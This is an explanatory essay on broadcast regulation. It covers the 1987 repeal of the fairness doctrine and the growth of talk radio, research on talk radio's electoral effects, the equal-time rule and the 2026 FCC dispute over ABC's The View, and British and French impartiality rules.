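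In June 1987 Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law before the FCC could abolish it, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. On 4 August the FCC voted 4 to 0 to abolish the doctrine, on the grounds that it violated the First Amendment and did not serve the public interest. Dennis Patrick, the FCC's chairman, later told Poynter that members of both parties had pressed him to keep the doctrine. He believed that they liked it because they could use it to intimidate opponents and discourage negative coverage. Supporters in Congress tried again in 1991 but gave up when President George H. W. Bush threatened another veto.

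The D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal in *Syracuse Peace Council v. FCC* (1989). As Magarian notes, the court accepted the commission's judgement about the public interest and did not decide whether the doctrine was constitutional. *Red Lion* therefore remained the Supreme Court's most recent ruling on that question. The FCC had ended the doctrine as a matter of policy, and no court had barred a future commission from reinstating it.

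The personal attack and political editorial rules remained in force for thirteen years after the doctrine ended. Broadcasters had asked the FCC to reconsider them, but the commission left the requests undecided. In October 2000 the D.C. Circuit responded to the delay by ordering the FCC to repeal both rules. The FCC deleted the fairness doctrine itself from its rulebook in August 2011, twenty-four years after it had stopped enforcing it.

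## What the repeal of the fairness doctrine changed

Many supporters of the fairness doctrine warned that without it stations would carry less information and stop covering public issues in a balanced way, as Hazlett and Sosa recount in *Chilling the Internet?* (1997). They were wrong about the amount of information, at least on AM radio, where more than a quarter of formats were news or talk within eight years of the repeal in August 1987. But the most popular new programmes were openly conservative, so the warning about balance was closer to the truth.

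The repeal may not have caused all of this, because the radio business was changing for other reasons at the same time. The increase in political talk also does not show that anyone's opinions changed, or that the repeal caused the Republican votes that followed.

### The growth of news and talk

Information formats made up 4.3 percent of formats on AM radio in 1975, still under 7 percent in 1987, and 27.6 percent by 1995, according to a paper by Hazlett and Sosa published by the libertarian Cato Institute. They counted news, talk, news/talk and public affairs as information, and used an industry yearbook that lists the formats each station broadcasts for more than 20 hours a week. Much of the growth came from the combined news/talk format, which the yearbook did not list until 1990 and which 854 AM stations had adopted by 1995.

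A statistical test on the AM figures found a significant change after 1987. Hazlett and Sosa found little effect from a deregulation in 1981, when the FCC dropped its guidelines for non-entertainment programming (8 percent of programming on AM stations and 6 percent on FM). They concluded that the doctrine had discouraged stations from airing controversial material, and that stations aired more of it once the FCC ended the doctrine. This is better evidence of a chilling effect than the FCC had in 1985, because it concerns what stations did rather than what their owners said about their motives.

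In the large markets that the ratings company Arbitron tracked, the number of talk stations was flat before the repeal and rose from 127 to 633 in the ten years after it, according to *From the Dial to the Aisle* (Pienkny, 2025). Listening to talk radio grew by 38 percent between 1987 and 1998, compared with 4 percent for the rest of radio. Rush Limbaugh, a conservative host with a local show in Sacramento, went national on 1 August 1988 with 56 stations. By 1993 he was on 610 stations and had more than 17 million listeners a week.

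A format label is a crude measure of public affairs coverage, though. A talk station may spend much of the day on relationship advice, and a music station counts as music whether or not it reads the news every hour. Those short bulletins reached people who had tuned in for the songs, much as the evening newscasts reached viewers who were waiting for a comedy, and stations had less reason to keep them after 1981. If many stations dropped them, the amount of political talk could have risen while fewer people heard any news at all, and the yearbook figures would not show it.

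### What else was changing in radio

AM stations needed new programming regardless of what the FCC did. Music was moving to FM because it sounds better there, and FM overtook AM in total listening in 1979. Music's share of AM formats fell from 91 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1995. Information formats gained about 23 of those 39 percentage points, and religious, foreign-language and other formats gained the rest. The number of AM stations with a sports format rose from zero to 325, although the fairness doctrine had hardly discouraged sports programming.

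The doctrine had applied equally to AM and FM, and the FCC repealed it for both on the same day, yet information rose only from 4.6 to 7.4 percent of FM formats over the twenty years. Repeal evidently did little for political talk where music was more profitable. But AM had been losing its music audience for years before 1987 without many stations turning to talk, so the loss of music does not explain the timing. Hazlett and Sosa combine the two causes, arguing that repeal let AM stations exploit an advantage they already had in talk.

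Satellites also made talk radio much cheaper. Many small stations could not afford the host, producer and call screeners that a local talk show needs. They could buy a syndicated show, which a network sells to many stations, but before satellites, networks had to send programmes over rented telephone lines, one at a time. Satellites let them send several at once for much less. The technology arrived in the early 1980s, several years before talk radio took off, though costs were still falling in the 1990s.

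Repeal may have mattered most in combination with satellites. Pienkny quotes the novelist David Foster Wallace, who argued in The Atlantic in 2005 that the end of the doctrine made a one-sided show easy to syndicate. In Wallace's account, a station could now buy three hours of Limbaugh a day without finding another three hours for the other side. This overstates the old requirement, since the doctrine never demanded equal time. But a station that filled its afternoons with Limbaugh would have had to find or produce some programming with opposing views.

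The personal attack rule remained formally in effect until 2000, so people Limbaugh attacked while he was building his audience could still demand time to reply. Either the duty to air contrasting views had been the bigger obstacle to shows like his, or stations had stopped worrying about the remaining rules.

Changes in ownership came too late to start the boom. Congress abolished the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own in 1996, a year after Hazlett and Sosa's data end. After that, large chains may have helped spread the same few shows.

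The sudden growth of talk radio after 1987 is hard to explain without the repeal. But AM stations' need for new programmes and the falling cost of syndication probably caused much of that growth, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### Conservative radio under the doctrine

There is some direct evidence that the doctrine had held back conservative radio in particular. Hazlett and Sosa describe a Democratic Party campaign in the early 1960s, drawing on a 1975 book by Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News. The party monitored right-wing stations, handed out kits explaining how to demand time under the doctrine, and helped the journalist Fred Cook with the complaint that became the *Red Lion* case. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under President Kennedy, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too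 expensive to continue. By November 1964 the campaign had sent stations 1,035 letters and won 1,678 hours of free airtime. Billy James Hargis had attacked Cook on air, and most of the stations that had carried his programme dropped it.

Even so, the doctrine did not eliminate partisan radio or its influence. Pienkny cites a 2024 study by Engist, Matzko and Merkus, which found that political radio between 1950 and 1970 had small conservative effects in presidential elections. So some of the influence that people attribute to the repeal already existed, on a smaller scale, while the doctrine was in force.

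### Did talk radio change votes?

Limbaugh's listeners voted Republican more often than other people, but that proves little about his influence, because Republicans were more likely to choose his show. Researchers also can't compare places with and without the doctrine, since the FCC repealed it for the whole country at once. Three working papers instead study places where people probably heard more talk radio for reasons unrelated to their politics.

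Pienkny studied 152 radio markets, which cover 576 counties and two thirds of the population. New talk shows had more room to grow in markets where talk had a small share of listening in 1980, because they faced less established competition. Each extra percentage point of talk listening in 1980 went with about half a point less growth by 1995.

Pienkny used this relationship to predict how much talk would grow in each market, then compared how counties with high and low predictions within the same state voted before and after the repeal. Because the prediction uses listening from 1980, it should leave out growth that happened only because an area later moved to the right.

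The two groups of counties voted alike from 1968 until the repeal. By 1992 a gap had opened, which lasted for decades. Pienkny estimates that the Republican vote share was higher in the quarter of counties with the highest predicted growth than in the quarter with the lowest, by 4.1 percentage points in presidential elections, 3.9 in Senate elections and 5.8 in House elections. Adjusting for differences in population density, rural population and education reduces these estimates to about 3.1, 2.2 and 4.2 points. Republican House candidates also became more conservative in areas with high predicted growth, while Democratic candidates showed no clear change.

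When Pienkny repeated the analysis with three music formats in place of talk, the effect disappeared, as it should if talk radio was responsible. The same method also shows about 12 percent more deaths from alcohol, drugs and suicide in the most exposed counties, which is harder to interpret. Talk radio may have contributed, perhaps by making listeners distrust doctors. But such a large effect on something so remote from politics could also mean that these counties were diverging for another reason.

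The markets Pienkny studied leave out most rural counties. *Political Talk Radio and Rural Conservatism* (Xiong, 2024) includes many of them, using elections from 1978 to 2000. Xiong reasoned that people would hear more talk radio if they spent a long time in the car and had few FM stations to choose from, since FM stations mostly played music. Surveys from 1994 and 1996 supported this. In counties with few FM stations, people who drove more were more likely to listen to political talk.

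Counties with few FM stations tend to be rural, and rural America was moving towards the Republicans for many reasons. Xiong therefore made the same comparison twice, once where commutes were long and once where they were short, and subtracted one result from the other:

*effect = (Republican gain with few FM stations − gain with many, where commutes are long) − (the same difference, where commutes are short)*

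The comparison cancels out anything that pushed all counties with few stations to the right, regardless of how long their residents' commutes were. The estimated effect on the Republican vote after 1988 is 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points, and the version with the most controls gives the lowest figure. When Xiong kept only counties that closely resembled each other, the estimate rose to around 6 points, but this used only about an eighth of the data.

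Xiong also looked at places where radio should have had no effect. In the National Radio Quiet Zone, around the border of Virginia and West Virginia, the government restricts transmitters to protect scientific and intelligence work. If long commutes mattered because of radio, they should not have predicted Republican gains there, and Xiong found no significant relationship. But this test used only 340 county election results, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the relationship Xiong found elsewhere. Adding other areas with almost no stations does not solve this problem. AM signals also travel a long way, so some residents may have been able to hear Limbaugh on stations outside the zone.

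**Accidental competition.** The reach of AM made it difficult to study Limbaugh's show directly, because almost everyone in the continental United States could receive it. Amarasinghe and Raschky, in *Competing for Attention*, which they first circulated in 2022 and later revised, measured how much competition the show faced from FM stations in each county. They adapted a standard index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of each competitor's share:

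*concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …*

A station with the whole market scores 1, and four equal stations score 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. A higher score means Limbaugh had fewer rivals for people's attention.

FM stations choose where to broadcast, and the places they choose may differ politically from others. Amarasinghe and Raschky therefore focused on signals that spill over a county line and cover a small part of the next county. A station was presumably not aiming at listeners there, so the competition it created was close to accidental.

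The study found that counties where Limbaugh faced less of this competition voted more heavily for Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020. A typical difference in exposure between counties (one standard deviation) was associated with a difference in the Trump vote of 2.5 to 3 percentage points before controls and about 1 point with all controls included. Exposure was unrelated to how counties had voted before the show began.

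Amarasinghe and Raschky see a clear effect only from the 2000 election, which differs from the timing Pienkny and Xiong found. They suggest that the show attracted little attention until the mid-1990s, but that is hard to reconcile with its 17 million weekly listeners in 1993. Another possible explanation is that recent maps of radio signals don't accurately show what people could hear in 1992.

Their results also fit poorly with Xiong's account of rural areas, since they found little or no effect in counties with fewer than 15,000 people. But their method may work badly in those counties, because a signal that covers only the edge of a thinly populated county may reach hardly anyone.

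### What listeners believed

Amarasinghe and Raschky also used surveys from 2006 to 2020 and found that people in counties more exposed to Limbaugh held much the same views on abortion, immigration and gay marriage as people elsewhere. But Republicans in these counties were more likely to call themselves strongly conservative, and Democrats were more likely to call themselves moderate.

Exposure also seems to have affected how people interpreted events. After mass shootings, Republicans in more exposed counties became more opposed to stricter gun control than Republicans elsewhere. After Limbaugh's death in February 2021, Covid-19 vaccination rose faster in counties where his show had faced less competition.

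Researchers differ on how this led to more Republican votes. Pienkny found no clear change in turnout and infers that talk radio persuaded people to switch. Amarasinghe and Raschky suggest that it made Republicans keener to vote, and that Democrats who became more moderate may have been less likely to vote. Either explanation could leave total turnout unchanged, so Pienkny's finding doesn't rule out the second.

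### How much of this was the repeal

All three papers estimate the effect of hearing more talk radio, whose growth had several causes. If half of that growth would have happened without the repeal, then roughly half of its effect on votes would have happened too. The papers also compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, so they miss any effect talk radio had on voters everywhere and cannot give a national total.

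The fairness doctrine was a condition of holding a broadcast licence. Cable channels do not need one, so keeping the doctrine would not have restrained Fox News. Fox also cannot have caused the earliest shifts in votes, because it did not launch until 1996. Amarasinghe and Raschky found that exposure to Limbaugh was unrelated to where Fox was available in 2000, and that the estimated effect of that exposure remained after they accounted for Fox.

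Opponents of the doctrine can fairly claim that political speech increased after its repeal, and that some of the new speech reached an audience that stations had not been serving. If this speech changed votes, that is not a harm in itself, since political argument is supposed to do that. Supporters can reply that much of the new speech came from one side. In 2010, eight of the ten most popular radio hosts were conservative and none were liberal, according to figures that Pienkny cites.

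Whether the common information base suffered depends on how one measures it. Limbaugh's syndicated programme gave millions of people some shared exposure, but most chose it because they liked its politics. Regular listeners probably heard fewer opposing views on the stations that carried it than the doctrine would have required. But Limbaugh may have offered an opposing view to people who had previously heard only network news.

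None of the three papers tested whether listeners knew more or less about public affairs, but there are reasons to worry. In March 1994 Limbaugh told his audience that Vince Foster, a Clinton White House aide, had been murdered. An inquiry later concluded that Foster had killed himself. The fairness doctrine would at most have led stations to air a reply.

Xiong's results lend some support to the old worry that a few stations could have too much influence. Long commutes were associated with Republican gains where people had only one or two FM stations, but the relationship disappeared where they had five or more. The extra stations mostly played music, so they probably weakened the effect of partisan talk by giving drivers something else to listen to rather than by exposing them to opposing views.

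## Equal time for political candidates

Section 315 of the Communications Act, usually called the equal-time rule, requires a station that lets one political candidate use its airtime to give rival candidates an equal opportunity. Congress first included this requirement in the Radio Act of 1927. Because the rule is in a statute, the FCC could not drop it as it dropped its own policy, the fairness doctrine, in 1987.

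For decades the rule hardly affected news and talk shows, because Congress and the FCC had exempted most of them. In January 2026 the FCC began to question whether talk shows were exempt, and one of the best-known shows soon stopped interviewing candidates in close races.

### From an appearance to a rival's request

The rule protects only "legally qualified" candidates. To qualify, a person must have publicly announced a run for office, meet the legal requirements for holding it, and either be on the ballot or be running a serious write-in campaign. A minor candidate who qualifies has the same rights as the front runner. Before a primary, only people seeking the same party's nomination count as rivals.

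The duty begins when a candidate "uses" a station. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies* (2026) explains that this covers almost any positive appearance in which viewers can recognise the candidate. A picture of a candidate in an opponent's attack advertisement therefore doesn't count. The candidate doesn't have to mention politics, though. When Ronald Reagan ran for president, a television broadcast of one of his old films, such as *Bedtime for Bonzo*, was a use, so stations kept the films off the air to avoid owing his rivals time.

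Comedy appearances can also trigger the equal-time rule. Three days before the 2024 presidential election, Kamala Harris appeared briefly on NBC's *Saturday Night Live*. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner and now its chairman, accused the show of breaking the law. *Unequal Enforcement of the Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) points out that there was no violation, because NBC offered Donald Trump time. Since the rule applies automatically, officials don't have to decide whether a joke is political, but it also covers appearances that tell voters nothing.

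A station that gives a candidate free time must record this in its online political file as soon as possible, so that rivals can find out. The station does not have to contact rivals, who must request time themselves, normally within a week of the appearance. It then owes them a similar amount of time in a slot that normally draws a similar audience. They must pay for this time if the first candidate paid, and otherwise get it free. A candidate with no money therefore gains nothing when an opponent buys advertisements. The Cullman principle was more generous, since it sometimes gave people free time to answer a paid message.

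The amount of airtime a station may owe depends on how many rivals a candidate has. ABC's *Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2026) notes that more than 60 people had qualified as candidates in California's primary for governor. If a station gave one of them a ten-minute interview that was not exempt, and all the others asked for the same, it would owe them about ten hours in total.

Stations also may not censor what a candidate says during a use. In 1956 WDAY, a North Dakota station, gave time to a Senate candidate who accused a farmers' organisation of plotting to set up a communist state. The organisation sued for defamation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that the station had no power to cut the accusation and so could not be liable for it. Voters therefore hear the candidate's own words, which may include false statements that an editor would have removed. An exempt interview is not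 a use, so the station can edit it like any other news.

### Advertisements and supporters

In the early 1970s Congress gave candidates two more rights. One was reasonable access, which applies only to candidates for federal office. A station can lose its licence if it repeatedly refuses to sell or give them reasonable amounts of airtime. The Supreme Court upheld this duty in 1981, after the three networks refused to sell President Carter's campaign a half-hour slot for December 1979.

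The reasonable access rule stops a station from avoiding equal time by refusing every advertisement in a Senate race. But the station can meet this duty by selling advertisements and does not have to interview anyone. It can also refuse advertising for state and local offices, as long as it refuses every candidate.

Candidates' other right is to low advertising rates. During the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, a station may charge a candidate no more than its lowest rate for the same class and length of advertisement in the same period. In March 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau, the staff office that handles political broadcasting, announced that some advertisements bought by political parties and joint fundraising committees also qualified for this rate.

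Four Democratic candidates for Congress objected that this would let Republican committees buy more advertisements against them for the same money. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with them by two votes to one on 25 August in *Sherrod Brown v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). The majority held that the statute plainly gives the lowest rate to candidates, and not to parties or to joint committees that include anyone other than candidates.

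The Supreme Court suspended that ruling ten days later, on 4 September, the day the 60-day period began (*National Republican Congressional Committee, et al. v. Sherrod Brown, et al*, 2026). The justices doubted that the appeals court could hear the case while the candidates' request for review was still before the FCC, and they did not decide who should get the rate. In the meantime, stations had to give the parties that rate, according to the law firm Lerman Senter's *Lowest Unit Charge Applies to Political Parties and Committees* (2026).

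*Supreme Court grants Republican emergency appeal on TV ad rates before midterms* (Whitehurst, 2026) reported that the national Republican party had much more cash than its Democratic counterpart, but some individual Democrats had raised more than their opponents. The dispute matters because a discount for candidates alone would have favoured those Democrats, and extending it to parties helped the Republicans. Neither version helps a candidate who can't afford to advertise at all.

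Section 315 has never covered a candidate's supporters, so a station could give them hours of airtime, keep the candidate off the air, and not have to offer the other side any time. In 1970 the FCC closed this gap under the fairness doctrine, after an inquiry from Nicholas Zapple, a lawyer for a Senate committee. Its rule became known as the Zapple doctrine, and it required a station that gave or sold time to a candidate's supporters to treat the opponent's supporters in much the same way.

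The Zapple doctrine outlived the fairness doctrine by many years, although hardly anyone used it. In 2012 two Milwaukee radio stations refused free time to supporters of Tom Barrett, the Democrat running against Governor Scott Walker in a recall election. Barrett's supporters complained that the stations had given free time to Walker's. The FCC rejected the complaint in 2014 on the grounds that the Zapple doctrine was an interpretation of the fairness doctrine and had no legal force without it. Since then, talk show hosts have been able to campaign for a candidate without their station having to give the other side airtime.

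### How the exemptions grew

At first, the FCC did not usually apply the rule to newscasts. That changed in 1959, when Lar Daly, a fringe candidate for mayor of Chicago who campaigned dressed as Uncle Sam, asked for equal time. Television newscasts had shown the incumbent, Richard J. Daley, carrying out his duties, including greeting the president of Argentina at the airport. The FCC ruled in Daly's favor. If that ruling had stood, every news report showing a mayor at work during a campaign could have entitled every challenger to equal time.

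Congress overrode the decision within months. It exempted candidates' appearances in newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries (if the appearance was incidental to the subject) and on-the-spot coverage of news events. Each had to be "bona fide", a term Congress left the FCC to define.

The equal-time rule still made televised debates difficult. Congress suspended it for the 1960 presidential race so that John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon could debate without the networks having to include minor candidates. The nominees in the next three elections held no televised debates, partly because of the rule and partly because the leading candidates did not always want to debate.

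In 1975, responding to a request from the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, the FCC ruled that a debate could count as a news event if someone other than a broadcaster organised it and stations covered it live. The League of Women Voters organised debates between Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter the following year. In 1983 the FCC let broadcasters stage debates themselves. These changes let organisers exclude all but the leading candidates, which gave voters more chances to see those candidates argue with each other.

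Talk shows were slower to gain exemptions. In 1960 the FCC refused one to *The Tonight Show*, a late-night entertainment programme whose host was then Jack Paar. To count as a bona fide news interview, a programme has to pass three tests:

- it is regularly scheduled
- the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it
- its producers choose the content, format and guests for their news value, and not to help or harm a candidacy

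The third test became much easier to pass in 1984, when the FCC exempted *Donahue*, a daytime show with audience participation. The FCC said its only concern was whether the station's claim of newsworthiness was reasonable. ABC's petition lists many similar later rulings, covering *The Jerry Springer Show*, Howard Stern's radio programme and interviews on the Christian Broadcasting Network's *The 700 Club*. The FCC exempted *The View*, ABC's daytime panel show, in 2002.

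*The Tonight Show* got its exemption in 2006. Phil Angelides, the Democratic candidate for governor of California, had complained that 11 stations broadcast an interview with his opponent, Arnold Schwarzenegger. The Media Bureau decided that the interview was bona fide news. Many broadcasters took this to mean that interviews on similar shows were exempt too.

### The 2026 revival

On 21 January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau told television stations that they had interpreted the 2006 decision too broadly. The bureau said the decision was a staff ruling about one programme, and that it had seen no evidence that the interviews on any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify for the exemption. It added that a show with partisan motives would not be exempt, and that any broadcaster that wanted certainty should ask for a ruling.

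The notice was a clear change in practice, although the bureau could point to the third test, which had always excluded shows that chose guests to help a candidate. In 2003 the FCC had told stations that they did not need a formal ruling if a programme met the standard. The bureau also made the debatable claim that the 2006 decision was the first to exempt a late-night talk show that was mainly entertainment. ABC's list includes *Politically Incorrect with Bill Maher*, a late-night comedy talk show that gained an exemption in 1999. If a staff ruling deserves little weight, so does the January notice, which also came from staff.

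James Talarico, a Democrat running in the Texas primary for the US Senate, soon became the test case. He appeared on *The View* on 2 February and also recorded an interview with Stephen Colbert for CBS's *The Late Show*. Colbert said CBS had told him not to air the interview, which CBS denied, according to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to 'Chill Critical Protected Speech'*. It went on YouTube instead, where the equal-time rule does not apply, and drew more than 9.4 million views.

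The online audience may have been larger than the one Talarico would have had on CBS. But people generally have to choose to watch a political interview on YouTube, while some of Colbert's television audience would have seen it while waiting for the comedy. Moving the interview online also meant that Talarico's opponents, who were other Democrats, including Representative Jasmine Crockett, had no claim to comparable time. Carr had criticised *The View* for hosting Democrats without offering time to Republicans, but the rule could not have given Republicans time to answer Talarico during a primary.

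On 11 February the Media Bureau asked KTRK, ABC's station in Houston, whether it had recorded Talarico's appearance on *The View* in its political file. KTRK replied the next day that it had not, because the programme was exempt. A week later Carr publicly confirmed that an enforcement action was under way, as Fortune's *First Colbert, now 'The View'* (2026) reported.

In March the bureau wrote again, noting that 19 ABC affiliates serving Texas had filed records of the appearance. The bureau took this as a sign that stations disagreed about the exemption. ABC answered that those stations had filed more than two weeks after the broadcast, apparently because the FCC had asked them to. If so, the filings are poor evidence of what the stations believed when they aired the show. They also came too late to be much use to Talarico's rivals, who normally had only a week to ask for time.

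The bureau then ordered KTRK to petition for a new ruling on *The View*, and in April it told ABC to apply early to renew its broadcast licences. ABC filed the petition on 7 May but argued that the bureau had no power to demand it. The network said the 2002 exemption was still valid and that applying the rule to *The View* would violate the First Amendment. When the FCC asked for public comment on 22 May, it called the 2002 ruling a letter from a staff member. It also asked whether the equal-time statute itself was constitutional.

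Noveck (2026) reports in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* that more than 77,000 comments had arrived by early July, and that ABC said most supported the show. In mid-July, the conservative host Sean Hannity's website carried a report, *FCC Poised to Rule ABC's "The View" Is Not a News Program* (2026), that the FCC was preparing to rule against ABC. The FCC had apparently not ruled by late September.

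### Why silence is the cheapest way to comply

The inquiry seems to have changed the programme without a ruling. *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026), an analysis published in July by the news site Semafor, found that *The View* had hosted no candidate in a competitive midterm race since Carr announced the investigation in February. It still interviewed politicians, including Vice President JD Vance and Senator Chris Murphy, neither of whom was up for election. Senator Cory Booker, who appeared in March, was up for election but had no primary challenger.

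A count of bookings on one show over five months is limited evidence. Tani did not report how many such candidates the show had hosted by the same point in earlier midterm years. A network source also told him that the show mostly books celebrities and national figures, so it might have turned some of these candidates down anyway.

But there is also evidence that the FCC inquiry was one of the show's motives for avoiding candidates. A representative of Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had suggested that he appear with Claire Valdez and Darializa Avila Chevalier, whom he was backing for Congress. According to an unnamed source whom Tani cites, the show was interested in Mamdani but said it could not accommodate the candidates. One reason its staff gave was that they were being cautious about candidates during the inquiry. They gave this explanation in a private conversation about bookings,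 and ABC declined to tell Semafor how the show was reacting. That makes it less likely that ABC was exaggerating, though it had an interest in showing that the inquiry was chilling speech.

The equal-time rule can discourage stations from interviewing candidates. A station that interviews one candidate may have to find time for many others, or pay lawyers to argue that it doesn't. If it interviews none, it has treated them all equally and doesn't have to give airtime to any. Section 315 sets no minimum amount of coverage, and the FCC, unlike the French regulator, does not add up each candidate's airtime. The fairness doctrine separately required stations to cover public issues, although the FCC almost never enforced that requirement.

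Equal-time rules can leave the public worse off than an unbalanced interview would if they lead a show to avoid candidates altogether. When *The View* interviews one candidate, its viewers learn something about that person and possibly about the race, and they may also hear from a rival who gets comparable time. If the show interviews neither, viewers who rarely follow politics may miss one of their few chances to come across either candidate.

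### Should the rule apply to talk shows?

The FCC argues that broadcasters received valuable public spectrum and should not use it to favour one candidate over another. The guests Tani lists from the 2024 campaign season are all Democrats. Trump had been on the show in earlier years, though, and ABC says hundreds of candidates from across the political spectrum have appeared. If any programme could escape the rule by calling its guests newsworthy, the rule would have little effect, because a network could promote one party's candidates every morning.

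Carr also rejects the claim that the FCC wants to choose the guests. In TheWrap's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Accuses Disney's ABC of 'Misinformation Campaign'*, he said the law requires comparable time and placement but does not dictate who appears on any particular show. He is right about this, since a station could give a rival a slot on another programme with a similar audience. But the station would still have to give up airtime, which is reason enough to avoid the first interview.

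Press freedom groups mainly object to this burden. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says in *Interviews on 'The View' should be exempt from FCC's equal time rule* (2026) that giving dozens of candidates equal time because one was interviewed isn't feasible. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, adds that the rule also burdens candidates who will not get interviews, and only in some media.

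The critics also object that the FCC left out talk radio. Section 315 covers both radio and television, and both use public spectrum, but the January notice addressed only television. Since the most popular political talk radio is largely conservative, this omission makes the policy look partisan. Media Action Center (2026), an advocacy group that supports equal opportunities for candidates, wants the FCC to apply the requirement to both radio and television. Tani reported that some Republicans believe Carr's approach could later be used against conservative radio.

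This objection is hard to answer because the FCC's own argument about spectrum gives no reason to exempt radio. But the objection does not show that talk shows should be exempt, and applying the rule to radio might lead radio hosts to stop interviewing candidates too.

The third test is also difficult to apply because it requires the FCC to decide why a producer invited someone, while the first two concern facts it can check. A guest list of mostly one party's candidates could reflect a wish to help that party, or just which candidates were in the news and agreed to come. Since 1984 the FCC had largely avoided this question by accepting any reasonable claim of newsworthiness. If it now looks for partisan motives, its decisions may depend on how officials feel about the show.

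### Did the rule help challengers and minor candidates?

In principle, minor candidates gain most from the equal-time rule, because they can claim time that no producer would have offered them, but the exemptions cover most of the airtime they would want. When *The View* interviewed Zohran Mamdani and Andrew Cuomo during the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Curtis Sliwa, the Republican nominee, did not appear. If the interviews had not been exempt, Sliwa could have asked for comparable time, but the show might also have invited none of the candidates.

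If stations respond to the rule by declining to host any candidates, challengers probably lose more than incumbents. Newscasts are exempt, and incumbents appear in them by doing their jobs, as Daley did in Chicago. A first-time candidate has fewer ways to become known. The two candidates whom *The View* could not accommodate were seeking their first terms in Congress, while the show kept booking well-known politicians who were not on the ballot.

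Tani's analysis does not show whether the missing interviews lost any candidate votes or left viewers knowing less about the candidates. The rule's effects over its longer history are also difficult to measure. It has applied to stations nationwide since 1927, so there are no American stations without it to use as a comparison. Comparing elections before and after the 1959 exemptions would also pick up the effects of television's rapid growth. It is plausible that equal time helped the few outsiders who got airtime win votes, but this remains unproven for challengers and minor candidates in general.

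## Impartiality codes and speaking-time counts in Europe

Britain and France still impose duties much like the fairness doctrine, on commercial channels as well as public ones. Britain uses a general standard called due impartiality, which requires broadcasters to treat views fairly in a way that suits the subject. France counts how many minutes politicians speak. Two channels with a strong political outlook have recently tested these systems. In Britain, GB News, which launched in 2021, employs serving right-wing politicians as presenters. In France, the news channel CNews belongs to a group controlled by the billionaire Vincent Bolloré.

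The British duties come with the licence that every television channel needs, including cable and satellite channels. They apply whether or not a channel uses scarce broadcast frequencies, so a British equivalent of Fox News would have to comply.

### What "due" allows

The Communications Act 2003 required the regulator, Ofcom, to write the duties into a code. Ofcom's *Due Impartiality and Due Accuracy and Undue Prominence of Views and Opinions* (2019) defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. Broadcasters do not have to give every view equal time or include every argument.

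All news must be duly accurate and impartial. In other programmes, the impartiality duty applies only to political or industrial controversies and current public policy. Presenters of discussion programmes may give their own opinions if they also represent alternative views adequately, but a channel's owners may not use the channel to air theirs.

On most subjects, a broadcaster can achieve balance over a series of programmes. But when it covers major matters, usually those of national importance, it must include a wide range of significant views and give them due weight, either in the same programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. The fairness doctrine was looser, since a station could balance a one-sided programme anywhere in its schedule.

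Under Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025), a programme at 3 am is very unlikely to balance one at 8 pm, and presenters may not bring up opposing views merely to dismiss them. If one side declines to appear, the broadcaster must still convey that side's views, perhaps by summarising them or putting them to a guest as questions.

Further rules apply during elections. Broadcasters must give parties and candidates due weight based on their past and current support, and Ofcom publishes a digest of the evidence of that support, according to RadioToday's *Ofcom updates election guidance for UK broadcasters*. A fringe candidate therefore can't claim as much time as the front runner, which the American equal-time rule would allow. Candidates may not present programmes, and discussion of the election must stop when the polls open. Political advertising is illegal on radio and television at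 all times. The election rules also apply to a by-election for a single parliamentary seat. In Holborn and St Pancras, they ran from 7 September to the close of polling on 8 October, according to RadioToday's *Ofcom reminds broadcasters over election rules* (2026).

### How Ofcom judges a complaint

Anyone can complain to Ofcom, which first decides whether the complaint raises a substantive issue and can ask the broadcaster for a recording. If it investigates, it normally sends the broadcaster a preliminary view, considers the reply and publishes a decision. Complainants don't have to show what else the channel aired, which was the hardest part of an American fairness complaint.

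In June 2023 the GB News presenter Martin Daubney gave his own views on small boats crossing the English Channel and interviewed Richard Tice, then the leader of Reform. In response to a single complaint, Ofcom ruled in *Martin Daubney (standing in for Laurence Fox)* that GB News had broken the impartiality rules on major matters.

For most breaches, the only penalty is that Ofcom publishes its decision. If a breach is serious or repeated, Ofcom can order the broadcaster to air a statement of the findings. It can also fine a commercial channel up to £250,000 or 5 percent of its relevant revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases revoke its licence.

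### GB News and the politician presenters

Ofcom's code bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless there is an exceptional reason. In 2023 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, delivered breaking news on his GB News discussion show. Ofcom found that two editions had broken the rules. On 28 February 2025 the High Court quashed both decisions, holding that a programme cannot be both news and current affairs and that the ban covered only news programmes. According to the BBC's *GB News wins Ofcom legal challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows*, Ofcom had never lost such a case before.

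Ofcom (2025) then withdrew three more breach decisions against GB News and dropped six open investigations, including one about the Labour politician David Lammy on the radio station LBC. It proposed extending the ban to politicians who present news in any type of programme. Almost all broadcasters preferred the existing wording, and many respondents feared that the change would in practice keep politicians from presenting anything.

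In October, Ofcom (2025) kept the rule unchanged but revised its guidance. If an MP presents news in a discussion programme, Ofcom is now likely to take the MP's status into account when deciding whether that news was duly impartial.

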